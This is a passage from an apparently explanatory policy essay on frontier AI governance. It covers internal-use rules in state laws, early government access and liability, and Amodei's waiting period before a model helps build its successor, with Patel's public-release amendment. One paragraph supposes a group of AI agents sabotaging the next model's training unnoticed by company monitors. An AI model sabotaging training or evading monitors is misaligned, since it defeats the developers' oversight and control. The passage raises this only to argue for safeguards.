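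The main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027), explicitly address internal use of frontier AI and call for quarterly summaries of it. But neither defines key terms such as "extensively", which help determine when the duties apply, and regulators have no independent way to verify the summaries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match the California law and the EU's code of practice, and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

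#### Early access for the US government

A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, because the government also used export controls against Anthropic in June and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

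When a firm can't release for 30 days, waiting even longer can become more attractive. In the example, a delay costs about 7 a month. For a firm that would pay for 200 of the harm, releasing after 30 days is worth about 73, barely more than the 72 it would get by completing three months of tests. If the government's tests are good, the firm also learns about dangers it would have missed. But a firm that fears an unpredictable order may keep quiet about a dangerous ability, which makes the government's tests less useful.

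#### Liability for carelessness

Amodei wants new rules to supplement existing liability law. Companies would still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but argues that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

A rule based on reasonable care gives firms more reason to test than to test well. In the earlier example, the firm's tests miss half of the dangerous models. If courts accept those tests as reasonable care and excuse the firm from paying, waiting is worth 95% × 80 = 76 to the firm, but only 1 once the harm to others is counted. The firm will test, but it gains nothing by improving the tests. To change this, courts would have to judge the quality of a company's tests, which the company knows far more about than anyone else does.

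### Amodei's waiting period

Most of these laws leave a company free to use a withheld model to build the next one. Amodei proposes that a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially. The government could also block either the release or the internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

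A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would ease the pressure from rivals, since every company under the law would lose the same time. It would also weaken one of the main financial reasons for withholding a model, because the company could not use the model to speed up research during the wait. But the law would not bind developers in other countries, and Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an international agreement.

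Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026) calls this inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate a takeoff in AI research from extremely capable AI. With one wait per generation, the delay would total only 84 days.

Two groups have estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

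| Waiting period | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

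The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the same model of progress, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland assumes the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

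Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. A delay can therefore greatly reduce a company's lead on one model while doing little to slow AI progress.

#### Patel's amendment

Patel would add the condition that a company could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been on public release for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable, the filtered version, had been on sale for at least 90 days.

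Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building other models. If a company's monitors can't catch a customer making a weapon, he doubts they would catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model's training. He therefore thinks the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting a model with AI research.

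General release raises the risk of misuse more than the risk of loss of control. A model might follow its developer's instructions reliably and still be dangerous in the hands of a customer who wants to make a biological weapon. A company could restrict the model to a few trusted researchers, but it can't choose its customers that carefully on general release. It may therefore have little need internally for filters that stop determined customers.

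The amendment would also give firms a new reason to release models they are unsure about. In the example, suppose that a firm pays for all the harm, its tests miss half of the dangerous models, and using the model for research is worth another 60 to it. Without the amendment, and leaving aside the risks of internal use, the firm gets the 60 whether or not it releases the model, and release after testing adds only 1. With the amendment, it gets the 60 only if it releases the model. Release after testing is then worth 1 + 95% × 60 = 58 more than withholding, ignoring the cost of the 90-day wait.

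The public would get earlier access and a better view of what the strongest models can do, but it would also bear more of the risk from imperfect tests. Amodei's proposal to let governments block releases could reduce that risk. If a government blocked a release under Patel's rule, the company could neither sell the model nor use it to build the next one.
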